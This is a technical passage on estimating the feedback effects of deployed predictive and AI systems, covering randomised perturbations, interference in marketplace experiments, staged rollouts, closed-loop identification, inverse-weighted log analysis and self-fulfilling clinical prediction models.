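They reduce the natural noise by estimating the next prediction from the current unperturbed one and subtracting the estimate, which can greatly reduce the number of observations needed. In Schmitt's example, the outcome has a variance of about 1.25 when the feedback is negligible, but only 0.25 once the engineer accounts for $H$. Without this step, the sample would have to be 312,500 instead of 62,500.

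The same step can also measure nonlinear feedback. Let $f(y)$ be the amount that publishing a prediction $y$ adds to the next prediction. Comparing cases with the same unperturbed prediction but different noise shows how $f$ changes near that prediction. Least squares combines these local changes into one curve. The curve can include a jump, such as at a threshold where the system starts to promote a result, if the engineer knows where to look for it.

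The method uses only differences, so it cannot determine the height of the curve. If publishing any prediction raised the next one by the same amount, the method could not detect that increase from the noise. The method also assumes that feedback adds to the prediction the system would otherwise have made.

They tested the method on a classifier from a working search engine, which its owner was about to connect more closely to other predictors. The test used artificial feedback, not live feedback. They took about 100,000 logged data points, used half to fit the classifier, and added feedback to the other half with about six rules. A typical rule raised one of the inputs at random if that input was already high and the previous prediction was positive. They simulated five periods, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50 to about 52.5 per cent.

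The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, although the rules broke the assumption that feedback simply adds to the prediction. This is encouraging because the average feedback was well within the classifier's ordinary noise. But the researchers had written the rules themselves and knew where to allow for a jump, so measuring feedback in a live system could be harder.

### What Schmitt's theorem guarantees

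Schmitt proves that random variation in the action is enough to estimate deployment risk, and gives a limit on the error from a finite sample. The engineer fits a linear regression with $p$ coefficients, one of which is $\beta$. Let $L$ be the greatest possible length of the vector of inputs and action, and let $\lambda$ be a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of their average product matrix, the quantity that measured variation in the coverage check. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the whole set of coefficients is at most

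$$\frac{\sigma L}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{2p\log(2p/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Multiplying this by $L$ gives $\epsilon_n$, a limit on the error in any predicted average outcome. If the forecast is never more than $B$ away from the true average outcome, the estimated deployment risk is off by at most $2B\epsilon_n+\epsilon_n^2$.

The theorem requires the operator to randomise the action, given what has happened so far, or to have another source of variation that works like randomisation. It also requires a linear response, bounded inputs, and noise with zero mean, constant variance and no extreme tails. It covers one step or a short horizon, so it doesn't predict where a market will settle after everyone has adapted.

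The guarantee is useful for showing that the error shrinks with more data, but it is too loose for planning a sample. For example, with two coefficients, $\sigma=0.5$, $L=2$ and a perturbation of standard deviation 0.1, $\lambda$ is about 0.01. For 62,500 observations, the 95 per cent bound is then about 1.7, whereas the usual margin of error on $\beta$ is 0.04. Guaranteeing 0.04 with the theorem would require about 110 million observations.

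If the true response is curved, some error remains no matter how much data the engineer collects. Schmitt shows that this remaining error can grow in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so very small perturbations can make the estimate fragile as well as imprecise.

### An experiment on search results

Outsiders can sometimes randomise a system's outputs without the owner's help. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much the order of search results affects clicks. For each Google or Bing search, their browser extension randomly showed the user either the original results page or an altered one, for example with the first two results swapped.

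Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers kept 45,625. They excluded clicks from each person's first four days, when awareness of the experiment might have affected behaviour, and clicks on elements they couldn't identify reliably. On Google, moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent. Moving it down two places cut the share by 27 percentage points.

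Shifting a result by one place therefore changed the outcome by 19 points, but shifting it by a second place added only eight more, so a single linear $\beta$ would be a poor summary. Position also affected lower results less. Swapping the second and third results lowered the second's outcome by about 6 points.

Larger changes to the page had larger effects. On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the box, advertisements and a drop of one place together reduced clicks on the first result by 66 per cent, but these searches made up only 3.2 per cent of the total. The effect of order also looked larger on Bing, but only about 500 of the clicks came from there.

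The researchers recruited the volunteers personally, so the sample may not represent all users. However, the effect of a drop of two places was similar to one the European Commission had reported for the United Kingdom in its case against Google over shopping results.

The experiment assumes that rearranging a page doesn't change how the person behaves in later searches. If the results became noticeably worse, users might stop trusting the first result or leave. The Commission had to stop its own Bing experiment after a week because the changes made the results worse for users. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small for this reason, and early feedback gave no sign that users noticed the changes. The experiment measures the immediate response to a small change well, but people might respond differently to a permanent one.

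### Why a small pilot can mislead

In the search experiment, one person's rearranged page doesn't change the page that another person sees. Drivers, traders and sellers affect one another much more. Suppose the town's developers give the app to a random group and keep showing savings of five minutes. The average journey times, in minutes, are then:

| Adoption share | Drivers with the app | Drivers without it | Whole town |
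|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 32.50 | 32.50 |
| 10% | 31.66 | 32.50 | 32.42 |
| 20% | 31.82 | 32.50 | 32.36 |
| 50% | 32.30 | 32.50 | 32.40 |
| 100% | 33.10 | – | 33.10 |

In a 10 per cent pilot, drivers with the app save 0.84 minutes compared with the others. At full adoption, the average journey is 0.6 minutes longer than if the app had never existed. The random assignment worked perfectly, but the difference between the groups leaves out any effect that falls equally on both. Each extra car on road A delays everyone there, with or without the app.

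Statisticians call this problem *interference*, and it can also exaggerate an effect. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) describes an email marketing test on eBay in which the simple comparison made the emails look about twice as effective as they were. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) cites empirical and simulation studies in which the bias ranged from a third of the true effect to its full size.

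Comparing whole markets doesn't help if the adoption share is too small. With $\beta=-1.35$ and $m=0.05$, the bold forecast has a risk of 0.25 and the cautious one 0.79, although the bold one is far worse at full adoption. At this adoption share, the bold forecast's risk is less than 0.005 above its historical value, and the engineer would need about 25,000 independent cases to detect the increase at two standard errors.

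A random perturbation also has a weaker effect in a small pilot. If only 5 per cent of a market's capital acts on a forecast, a change of 0.1 in the forecast changes the total action by 0.005. The sample needed then rises from 62,500 to 25 million. An operator who keeps a pilot very small to protect the market therefore can't expect to measure the market's response quickly.

The town's developers can partly avoid the problem by measuring each driver's choice of road instead of the journey time. A driver deciding at home responds mainly to the number on her screen, so the developers can use the coin tosses to find out how many drivers will switch roads. They can then calculate the journey times from the known relation between cars and delay. Where no such relation is known, the experiment has to include the shared effect.

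### Randomising regions and time periods

One way to do this is to randomise whole groups, chosen so that people who affect one another are mostly in the same group. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, tested this on Airbnb, the short-term rental website. They sorted listings into clusters of similar properties. In a random quarter of the clusters, they chose separately for each listing whether to charge a higher platform fee. In the rest, every listing in a cluster got the same fee.

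With fees assigned listing by listing, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. Comparing the two designs showed that at least 19.76 per cent of this apparent reduction came from interference between listings. Guests who avoided a listing with a higher fee could book a similar one nearby with a lower fee, which widened the difference in bookings between the two. If every listing had the higher fee, guests would not have that alternative.

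*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, also tested a change to the machine-learning model that suggests prices to hosts. The new model suggested higher prices on average. The estimated loss of bookings was statistically significant when the model was assigned listing by listing, but smaller and not significant when it was assigned by cluster. Interference caused an estimated 54 per cent of the apparent loss, but the difference between the designs wasn't significant either. Hosts could ignore the suggestions, which made any effect harder to detect.

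Randomising by cluster reduces precision because there are fewer independent units, and some effects still cross cluster borders. In some markets, nobody can draw sensible borders, though cities are often easier to separate. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes an experiment in which eBay stopped buying search advertisements in a sample of cities and continued elsewhere. The results did not carry over well to most other online retailers, because competitors could attract their customers if they stopped advertising. A value of $\beta$ measured at one company could similarly be wrong for another.

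The operator can also run a *switchback* experiment, switching the system on and off for everyone in randomly chosen periods. This would suit the town because it has only one road network. If the daily average journey time has a standard deviation of two minutes, the developers need 200 days with the app and 200 without it to estimate the difference in average journey time with a standard error of 0.2 minutes.

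Switchbacks work poorly when effects carry over from one period to the next. A driver who discovers road A on Monday may take it on Tuesday without the app. According to Holtz and colleagues, Airbnb guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book, so a booking made under one setting may depend on prices they saw under another. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer periods to compare.

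### Raising adoption in steps

Many companies release changes in steps so they can stop if something goes wrong. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, give the example of LinkedIn raising the share of users who receive a change from 1 to 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent over five days. They show how to use the average outcome at each step to predict the effect at full adoption, without knowing who affects whom.

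They assume that a person's outcome depends on the combined effects of small groups of other people. If the largest such group has $k$ members, the average outcome is a polynomial of degree $k$ in the adoption share, so $k+1$ measurements determine it. In the town, the average journey takes

$$32.5-m+1.6m^2$$

minutes. The squared term comes from pairs of drivers, because each driver who moves to road A delays the others who do the same. Exact measurements at 0, 10 and 20 per cent would therefore predict the correct 33.1 minutes at full adoption. A straight line through the first and last of these would predict 31.8, which is an improvement instead of a loss.

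Real averages contain errors, and extrapolation magnifies them. If each average has an independent standard error of 0.6 seconds, the predicted change at full adoption has a standard error of 59 seconds, which is larger than the true change of 36 seconds. With steps at 0, 25 and 50 per cent, the standard error falls to 6 seconds. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2024) gives the general rule that extrapolation multiplies the variance by a factor of about $(k/p)^{2k}$, where $k$ is the group size and $p$ is the largest share. At a share of 20 per cent, this factor is 10,000 for pairs and about 11 million for groups of three.

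They propose choosing part of the population first and giving the system to a higher share of it. An operator who can expose only 20 per cent of users could choose 40 per cent of all users and give the system to half of that group. This reduces the variance but leaves out effects between the chosen people and everyone else. In the town, where drivers share the roads, the expected estimate would be a saving of 0.36 minutes instead of a loss of 0.6. The method would work much better if the operator could choose two out of five separate towns.

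A staged release also mixes the effect of adoption with the effect of time. If schools close just before the share rises to 20 per cent, the traffic will improve and the app will appear to have caused it. Leaving some comparable regions at the old share would help detect this. The operator also has to wait long enough at each step for people to adjust.

The engineer can fit deployment risk as a function of adoption, which Schmitt calls a *crowding curve*, in the same way. The bold forecast's risk is 0.32 at $m=0.2$, and measuring it with a standard error of 0.01 would take 2,100 independent cases. If the engineer knows the historical risk and that the gap between it and deployment risk is proportional to $m^2$, she can multiply the gap by 25 to predict a risk of about 2.07 at full adoption. The standard error grows to 0.25, which is still small enough to reject the bold forecast in favour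 of the cautious one, whose risk at full adoption would be 0.42. A pilot at 5 per cent adoption would need about 330,000 cases to make this prediction with the same precision.

The prediction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the effect of the action grew with $\sqrt{m}$, the gap would grow with $m$ instead of $m^2$, and the same calculation would predict a risk of 9.4 when the true value was still 2.07. The engineer should therefore measure at several shares and check the curve before she extrapolates it.

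### When randomisation costs too much

In the town, the experiment is small compared with the harm it could prevent. If the developers showed drivers savings of four or six minutes, they would need about 8,400 independent choices to distinguish 40 drivers per minute from the critical value of 25 by three standard errors. They could get these from 200 drivers in 42 mornings. After a harmful release, 1,000 drivers would lose a total of ten hours every morning.

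However, the people a pilot harms may not have agreed to it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues told their volunteers the purpose of the study, asked for their consent and did not store their searches or the sites they visited. But if a fifth of the town's drivers use the app, people who have always taken road A lose 48 seconds each morning, even if they never installed it. A larger pilot reveals more about interference because it affects more of these people.

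Some outputs are too important to change at random. Few people would accept a hospital adding noise to a sepsis warning, or a court adding it to a defendant's risk score, just to measure feedback. Schmitt recommends randomising small exposures only where this is ethical and legal. A hospital that can't install a new system everywhere at once could still randomise the order in which its wards receive it. It could also randomise only cases near the threshold for action, where doctors are unsure which choice is better, but it would learn little about patients far from that threshold.

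Otherwise, the engineer has to look for variation that arose without an experiment. *Performative Power* (2022) uses a study of search advertisements by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which found that an advertisement in the first position got 0.0048 more clicks per display than one in the second, an increase of 21 per cent over the second position's average. The study used a *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Two otherwise similar advertisements with nearly equal auction scores can end up in different positions.

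The school district in the earlier example could compare students with predicted chances of 49 and 51 per cent, on either side of its threshold for offering help. Hospitals can sometimes compare scored patients with those the software happened to leave unscored, though the two groups may differ in other ways. An outage can also work as an experiment, but only if its cause doesn't affect the outcome in some other way. If a storm takes the navigation app offline, slow traffic that day may be due to the storm rather than the outage.

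## Fitting a model to data recorded while the loop is running

Most operators already have plenty of logs, but their systems were influencing the process when the logs were recorded. Operators often can't switch the feedback off to get better data. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, gives three reasons: the process may be unstable without feedback, an interruption may cost too much, or the feedback may be an inherent part of the process.

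Fitting a model to data recorded while the loop is running is called *closed-loop identification*. Sobolic, Aljanaideh and Bernstein (2018), in *A numerical investigation of direct and indirect closed-loop architectures*, name two difficulties. The input may vary too little, and it may be correlated with the noise, because feedback makes it depend on earlier outputs that already contain noise.

### What a fixed rule hides

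Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, shows the first difficulty with a process that has two unknown coefficients and a rule that sets its input:

$$y(t)+a\,y(t-1)=b\,u(t-1)+e(t),\qquad u(t)=-f\,y(t).$$

Let $y$ be the number of cars above normal on a road, counted every ten minutes. Let $u$ be the number of extra drivers an app sends there, which is negative when the app sends drivers elsewhere. The noise $e$ is unpredictable, and $b$ is the textbook symbol for the feedback coefficient $\beta$.

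Suppose that $a=-0.9$, $b=0.5$ and $f=0.4$. Without the app, 90 per cent of any excess traffic would still be there ten minutes later. With it, every ten excess cars cause the app to send four drivers away, which lowers the next count by two, so only 70 per cent remains. Substituting the rule into the first equation gives

$$y(t)=-(a+bf)\,y(t-1)+e(t).$$

The log therefore determines $a+bf=-0.7$, but not $a$ or $b$. Every pair with this sum fits equally well, however long the log is. Three such pairs imply very different things about what would happen under another rule:

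| $a$ and $b$ | Excess left after ten minutes, $f=0.4$ | App off | $f=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 and 0.5 (true) | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| −0.7 and 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| −1.1 and 1.0 | 70% | 110% | 30% |

If the second pair were true, the app would have no effect. If the third were true, the app would be the only thing stopping the excess from growing by 10 per cent every ten minutes. A city considering a ban on the app would need to know which pair was right, but it couldn't find out from the log. The input varies, but it always equals −0.4 times the traffic, so the engineer can't separate their effects.

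Running the app at a second setting solves the problem. At $f=0.8$, 50 per cent of the excess remains, so $a+0.8b=-0.5$. Subtracting $a+0.4b=-0.7$ leaves $0.4b=0.2$, which gives $b=0.5$ and $a=-0.9$. Pelckmans proves that any two different settings are enough for this model, but settings that are close together give imprecise estimates. With 10,000 records at each setting, the standard error of $b$ is about 0.03 for settings of 0.4 and 0.8, and about 0.26 for settings of 0.4 and 0.44. As in a staged release, the dates of the change should also be unrelated to the traffic.

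A delay in the rule can sometimes remove the ambiguity too. If the app reacted to counts that were ten minutes old, the log would follow $y(t)=0.9\,y(t-1)-0.2\,y(t-2)+e(t)$, and the engineer could work out $a$ and $b$ from the two coefficients. But she would have to be sure that, without the app, traffic depends only on the latest count. If it also depends on the count before that, the ambiguity returns.

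### How noise gets into the input

Suppose an accident blocks a lane for an hour. Traffic builds up, the app sends drivers elsewhere, and the road stays busy because the lane is still blocked. In the log, heavy traffic follows the app's rerouting. A method that assumes the input is unrelated to the noise will attribute part of the accident's effect to the app.

It can even get the sign of the effect wrong. In the example, sending one extra driver in every interval would eventually add $b/(1+a)=5$ cars to the road. *Spectral analysis*, a standard open-loop method, estimates such effects from how the input and output vary together at each frequency. Suppose the app also follows an outside signal $r$ that is unrelated to the traffic, so that $u(t)=r(t)-0.4\,y(t)$. For slow variations, the estimate then approaches

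$$\frac{5\,\Phi_r-0.4\,\Phi_v}{\Phi_r+0.16\,\Phi_v},$$

where $\Phi_r$ is the power of the outside signal and $\Phi_v$ is the power of the disturbances to the traffic. If the two are equal, the estimate is 3.97 instead of 5. If the disturbances have ten times the power, it is 0.38. Without any outside signal it is −2.5, which would mean that sending drivers to a road reduces its traffic. The method has merely recovered the app's own rule, $u=-0.4y$, rearranged as $y=-2.5u$.

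### The direct, indirect and joint methods

Engineers have three main ways to deal with this.

The *direct method* uses only the recorded inputs and outputs, so the engineer doesn't need to know the rule or the outside signal. She fits a model from $u$ to $y$ as if the data came from an open loop, but she also fits a model of the noise, which describes how a disturbance at one moment carries over to later ones. According to Enqvist, the estimates converge to the true values with the best possible accuracy if the data are informative and the model can describe both the process and the noise.

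If the noise model is wrong, the estimate is usually biased. When the engineer fits the process and noise models with separate parameters, the bias $B$ at each frequency satisfies

$$|B|^2=\frac{\lambda_0}{\Phi_u}\cdot\frac{\Phi_u^e}{\Phi_u}\cdot|H_0-H|^2 .$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the variance of the unpredictable part of the noise, $\Phi_u$ is the power of the input, and $\Phi_u^e$ is the part of that power due to noise passing through the feedback. $H_0$ and $H$ are the true and fitted noise models. The three factors multiply, so the bias is small if the noise is low compared with the input, feedback contributes little to the input, or the noise model is nearly right. A stronger outside signal reduces two of the factors. If it raises the input's power tenfold while the feedback part stays the same, the bias falls to a tenth.

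Enqvist, who teaches at Linköping University, shows why the noise model matters using 10,000 samples from a process under feedback. The process is first-order, like the road in the traffic example, but its noise is second-order, so disturbances carry over in a more complicated way. An *output-error* model has the right order for the process but assumes that disturbances don't carry over. It is biased here, although it would converge to the right answer on open-loop data. A *Box–Jenkins* model, which also describes the noise with the right order, is accurate. An engineer who doesn't know the order can fit a very large linear model and then simplify it. In the example, a model with 150 coefficients was fairly accurate, and simplifying it to first order improved it. *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999) also shows how to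 set up the noise model to avoid the bias.

The *indirect method* requires a measured outside signal and exact knowledge of the rule. The engineer first fits the response of $y$ to $r$, which is an open-loop problem because $r$ doesn't react to anything. She then uses the rule to work back to the process. With an outside signal, the traffic example becomes

$$y(t)=0.7\,y(t-1)+0.5\,r(t-1)+e(t).$$

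The coefficient of $r$ gives $b=0.5$, and the other coefficient gives $a+bf=-0.7$. Since she knows $f=0.4$, she gets $a=-0.9$. She can use any open-loop method for the first step, including one with a simplified noise model. But if she wrongly believes that $f$ is 0.5, she gets $a=-0.95$, and her estimate of the long-run effect of one driver doubles from 5 cars to 10. Enqvist warns that the same kind of error arises when a controller reaches a limit that isn't in its formula. AI services have many such exceptions, for example a cap on how many drivers an app may send down one street, or an editor who overrides a ranking.

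The *joint input-output method* treats both $u$ and $y$ as responses to the outside signal. The engineer estimates the effect of $r$ on each, then divides the effect on $y$ by the effect on $u$. If $r$ rises permanently by one driver, traffic settles 1.67 cars higher. The app reacts to the extra traffic, so $u$ rises by only 0.33. Dividing 1.67 by 0.33 gives the correct 5 cars per driver, and she doesn't need to know the rule. In a *two-stage* version, she first estimates the part of the input that the outside signal caused, then fits the output to that part. In Enqvist's example, this gives an accurate result even with the output-error model.

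Economists call the same idea *instrumental variables*. An instrument changes the input and can affect the output only through that input. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses a signal injected into the input as an instrument when the feedback is unknown.

The joint method is weak because it relies on a division. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, explain that noise can bring the divisor close to zero, so the estimate's theoretical variance may be infinite. They also show that the direct and indirect estimates are poor at frequencies where the feedback controls the process well. An AI system's logs therefore contain less information about its process when the system keeps that process steadier. At $f=0.4$, the app cancels two thirds of a slow outside signal, so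 the engineer needs nine times as much data as in open loop for the same precision. At $f=1.8$, it cancels 90 per cent, and she needs a hundred times as much.

Enqvist expects the indirect and joint methods to be less precise than the direct one, but Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, find the same variance for all the methods they compare. Their result is for models with many parameters, fitted to far more data points than parameters, so the direct method's advantage probably matters most for small models. That advantage also depends on a correct noise model, which the other two methods don't need.

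The same problems arise with neural networks. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) fits networks to data from a simulated robot that a controller pulls towards a target. A model scores 100 for a perfect match, 0 if it is no better than a constant average, and below 0 if it is worse. When the outside signal was weak, a standard network fitted by the direct method scored 86 with the controller running and −170 without it, even though the data contained no noise.

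They then strengthened the outside signal and added noise that carried over from one step to the next. As the noise grew, their direct model's open-loop score fell from 82.9 to −7.0, and their indirect model's fell from 86.7 to 60.9. At the highest noise level with the controller running, however, the direct model scored 87.8 and the indirect model 82.7. An engineer who tested both models only in closed loop would therefore have chosen the direct model, even though it described the robot worse.

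The version of the indirect method that Meroi and colleagues use is also biased when the process is nonlinear, and the bias grows with the square of the noise. They point out that joint methods don't extend easily to general nonlinear processes, which limits the use of those methods for AI systems.

### Logs of a system that chose what to show

A recommender's log records how people responded to what the system showed them, but not how they would have responded to anything else. The system also chose each item because it predicted that the person would like it, so the choice is correlated with the response.

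Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, found a misleading pattern in logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. People clicked on the second advertisement on 7.5 per cent of pages where the system's forecast for the top one was high, and on 6.2 per cent of the others, so a popular top advertisement seemed to help the one below it. But when they split the pages by the system's forecast for the second advertisement, its click rate in both groups was lower on pages with a high forecast for the top one, at 4.8 against 5.1 per cent in one group and 15.6 against 18.1 per cent in the other. The likely explanation is that people searching for something to buy click more on every advertisement. Splitting the data by another variable could reverse the result again.

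The operator can avoid this problem by making some choices at random and recording the probability of each one. For visit $i$, let $x_i$ be what the system knew, $s_i$ what it showed and $y_i$ the response. The average response under a new rule is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s_i\mid x_i)}{p_{\text{log}}(s_i\mid x_i)} .$$

This method is called *inverse weighting*. The ratio resembles the one for shifted inputs, but it corrects for the system's own choices. The operator knows the probabilities of those choices exactly because its software set them.

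Take an invented film service with 1,000 visits, half from regular users and half from newcomers. On each visit, it recommends either a documentary or a comedy:

| Visitor and film | Logged probability | Times shown | Clicks | Clicks ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, documentary | 0.8 | 400 | 160 | 200 |
| Regular, comedy | 0.2 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| Newcomer, documentary | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
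| Newcomer, comedy | 0.8 | 400 | 80 | 100 |

Documentaries had a higher click rate than comedies, 34 per cent against 26, only because the service mostly showed them to regulars, who click more on everything. Both groups are in fact ten percentage points more likely to click on the comedy. Inverse weighting correctly predicts 250 clicks if the service always shows the documentary and 350 if it always shows the comedy. The analyst doesn't need to know who was a regular, as long as the log contains the probability with which the service made each choice.

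Inverse weighting has the same limits as reweighting for shifted inputs. It fails if the service never shows regulars the comedy, just as $b$ can't be determined from the traffic log if the app always follows $u=-0.4y$. If the service shows an item one time in a thousand, evaluating a rule that always shows it requires giving each of those records a weight of 1,000.

Bottou and colleagues therefore discard records whose weights exceed a limit and report how far this could lower the estimate. If the discarded cases would make up 4 per cent of the new rule's choices, the predicted click rate could be up to 4 percentage points too low. To remove this uncertainty, the operator would have to randomise more widely, not just collect more data in the same way. They separately report ordinary sampling error, which does shrink with more data.

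They tested the method on the minimum score an advertisement needs to appear above Bing's search results. For five weeks, the system multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, on 22 million result pages. From these records they predicted what would happen if the minimum were about 18 per cent lower. The predictions closely matched the results from a separate group of pages that used the lower minimum. The randomisation slightly increased the number of advertisements above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

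This is strong evidence that the method can predict immediate responses. But the system randomised each page separately, so the test could not show how a person would react to months of pages with more advertisements. Bottou and colleagues explicitly assume that users and advertisers don't react to the change. They recommend also tracking signs of satisfaction, such as human ratings of the advertisements' relevance.

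A *doubly robust* estimate can be more precise than one that uses inverse weighting alone. It starts with a model that predicts the response to every option, and applies the inverse weights only to that model's errors. When the predictions are good, the large weights magnify only small errors. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the logged probabilities are right.

*Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017) notes that commercial translation systems usually avoid randomising their outputs because of the risk. In its experiments with simulated user feedback, learning from logs without random choices still improved translations by up to 2 points on BLEU, a common measure of translation quality. One possible reason is that sentences share words and phrases, so the system tries the same phrase in many contexts. A recommender that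 never shows a film to a certain group lacks this substitute for randomisation.

Language models usually choose their words at random, with probabilities that the operator can record. To weight an answer, however, the operator must multiply together the ratios of new to old probability for all its words. If a new version makes each of 200 words 5 per cent more likely, the answer gets a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. Inverse weighting is therefore much more practical for short choices, such as which of three answers to display, than for whole conversations.

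All of these methods require the operator to record the probability of each choice when the system makes it, along with the inputs, the available options and the software version. Reconstructing the probability later may be impossible if the model or its inputs have changed.

### When closed-loop data suit the purpose better

Data from a running loop can be better than open-loop data when the engineer wants to improve the rule rather than understand the process in general. In the traffic example, the three pairs of coefficients make the correct prediction at $f=0.4$. At $f=0.5$, 65 per cent of the excess would remain, and the two wrong pairs predict 70 and 60 per cent, so they are off by five percentage points, compared with 20 if the city switches the app off. Their errors in $a$ and $b$ largely cancel when the new rule is close to the old one.

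Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, prove a general version of this. If an engineer can take a fixed number of measurements and her only aim is to design a good controller, she should collect them in closed loop for an important class of designs. For two common designs, the best controller to run during the measurements is the ideal one she is trying to find.

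An engineer can't collect data with the ideal controller running, because she doesn't know that controller yet. One practical proposal is to collect some of the data in open loop, fit a model to it and design a first controller. She then runs this controller while she collects the rest of the data, and fits the final model to the new data. If there are enough measurements in total, this gives a better result than collecting all the data in open loop.

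This can be reconciled with the finding by Gevers and colleagues that closed-loop data give less precise models. For the same total input power, the variance doubles if noise fed back through the loop contributes as much to the input as the outside signal does. But closed-loop data also make the errors in the process model and the noise model correlated, and these errors can partly cancel in a controller that depends on both models. If the controller depends only on the process model, open-loop data are better.

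The proof by Hjalmarsson and colleagues also assumes a linear process that the model can describe exactly, so it is only an analogy for AI systems. The analogy is reasonable for small updates. If a new recommender makes nearly the same choices as the old one, the weights on the old records stay close to 1 and the estimates are precise. The same logs may be almost useless for evaluating a very different recommender, or for answering a regulator who asks what would happen without one.

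### Why a new rule needs a new fit

The 70 per cent figure reflects the combined effect of the road and the app. If the operator raises $f$ from 0.4 to 0.8, only 50 per cent of the excess will remain after ten minutes, even though the road and the drivers have not changed. A model fitted to the old log will still predict 70 per cent.

An engineer who has estimated $a$ and $b$ separately can calculate the new figure without waiting for new data. She should still refit the model when the new data arrive, because drivers may respond differently to a stronger rule (the Lucas critique).

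Changing a predictor can have the same effect as changing the rule, because other parts of the system use its output. Bottou and colleagues describe a proposal to make Bing's click forecasts more accurate by taking the top advertisement into account. On searches by people who want to buy something, this would lower the forecasts for the second advertisement, so it would reach the minimum score for the prominent position less often. They expect the more accurate model to lose clicks and money unless the operator also adjusts the minimum, and the old logs don't show how well the system would perform with both changes.

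Combining logs from before and after a change can produce a model that is wrong for both periods. If half the traffic records come from each setting, and the true persistence is 70 per cent under one and 50 per cent under the other, the engineer gets about 62 per cent when she fits a single figure to all of them. If the log also records which setting was running, she can determine both $a$ and $b$ from the same data.

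## Reading a model's results after release

Because of feedback, good accuracy after release doesn't show that a model helped, and poor accuracy doesn't show that it failed.

Suppose a hospital's model correctly predicts that each of 1,000 patients has a 40 per cent risk of a heart attack without treatment. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30 per cent, and the treatment halves the risk, so 200 patients have heart attacks instead of 400. An analyst who compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the model overpredicts by a factor of two.

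If the hospital refits the model to these records without accounting for the treatment, the new model will predict a 20 per cent risk. This is below the threshold, so doctors will stop treating these patients and the number of heart attacks will rise back to 400.

The new figure is correct for patients who get the treatment, and a manager could use it to plan how many beds the hospital needs. Doctors deciding whom to treat need the risk without treatment, which is still 40 per cent.

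If the treatment had done nothing, 400 patients would have had heart attacks, as predicted, and the original model would have looked perfect. The review *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) makes the same point about intensive care, where successful treatment can look like model error. Fybish and Susnjak give an example of the opposite, in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that the patient will probably die. If she then dies, the prediction counts as correct in the records, even if treatment would have saved her.

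### When a model ranks patients well and harms them

Many analysts judge a model by its *discrimination*, which is how well it ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event was given a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

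If the example includes another 1,000 patients with a 10 per cent risk, whom doctors don't treat, the model's AUC is 0.70 without treatment and 0.60 once doctors treat the high-risk group. If a better treatment cut the 40 per cent risk to 10 per cent, the AUC would fall to 0.50. The model would appear no better than chance, although doctors had prevented 300 heart attacks by acting on its predictions.

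A model's AUC can rise even when using the model harms patients, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). In their hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then keeps the treatment only for patients with slow-growing tumours, who are expected to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it would have helped.

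As an invented example, suppose that 60 per cent of 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 1,000 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive that long with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without it. Withholding radiotherapy from the second group causes 200 more deaths within six months, but it raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71 because it doubles the difference in survival between the groups. Doctors do use some predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

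They call a model *harmful* to a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse than under the old treatment policy. They call a model and its treatment threshold *self-fulfilling* if the AUC stays the same or rises after release. This definition of self-fulfilling is statistical and narrower than Merton's.

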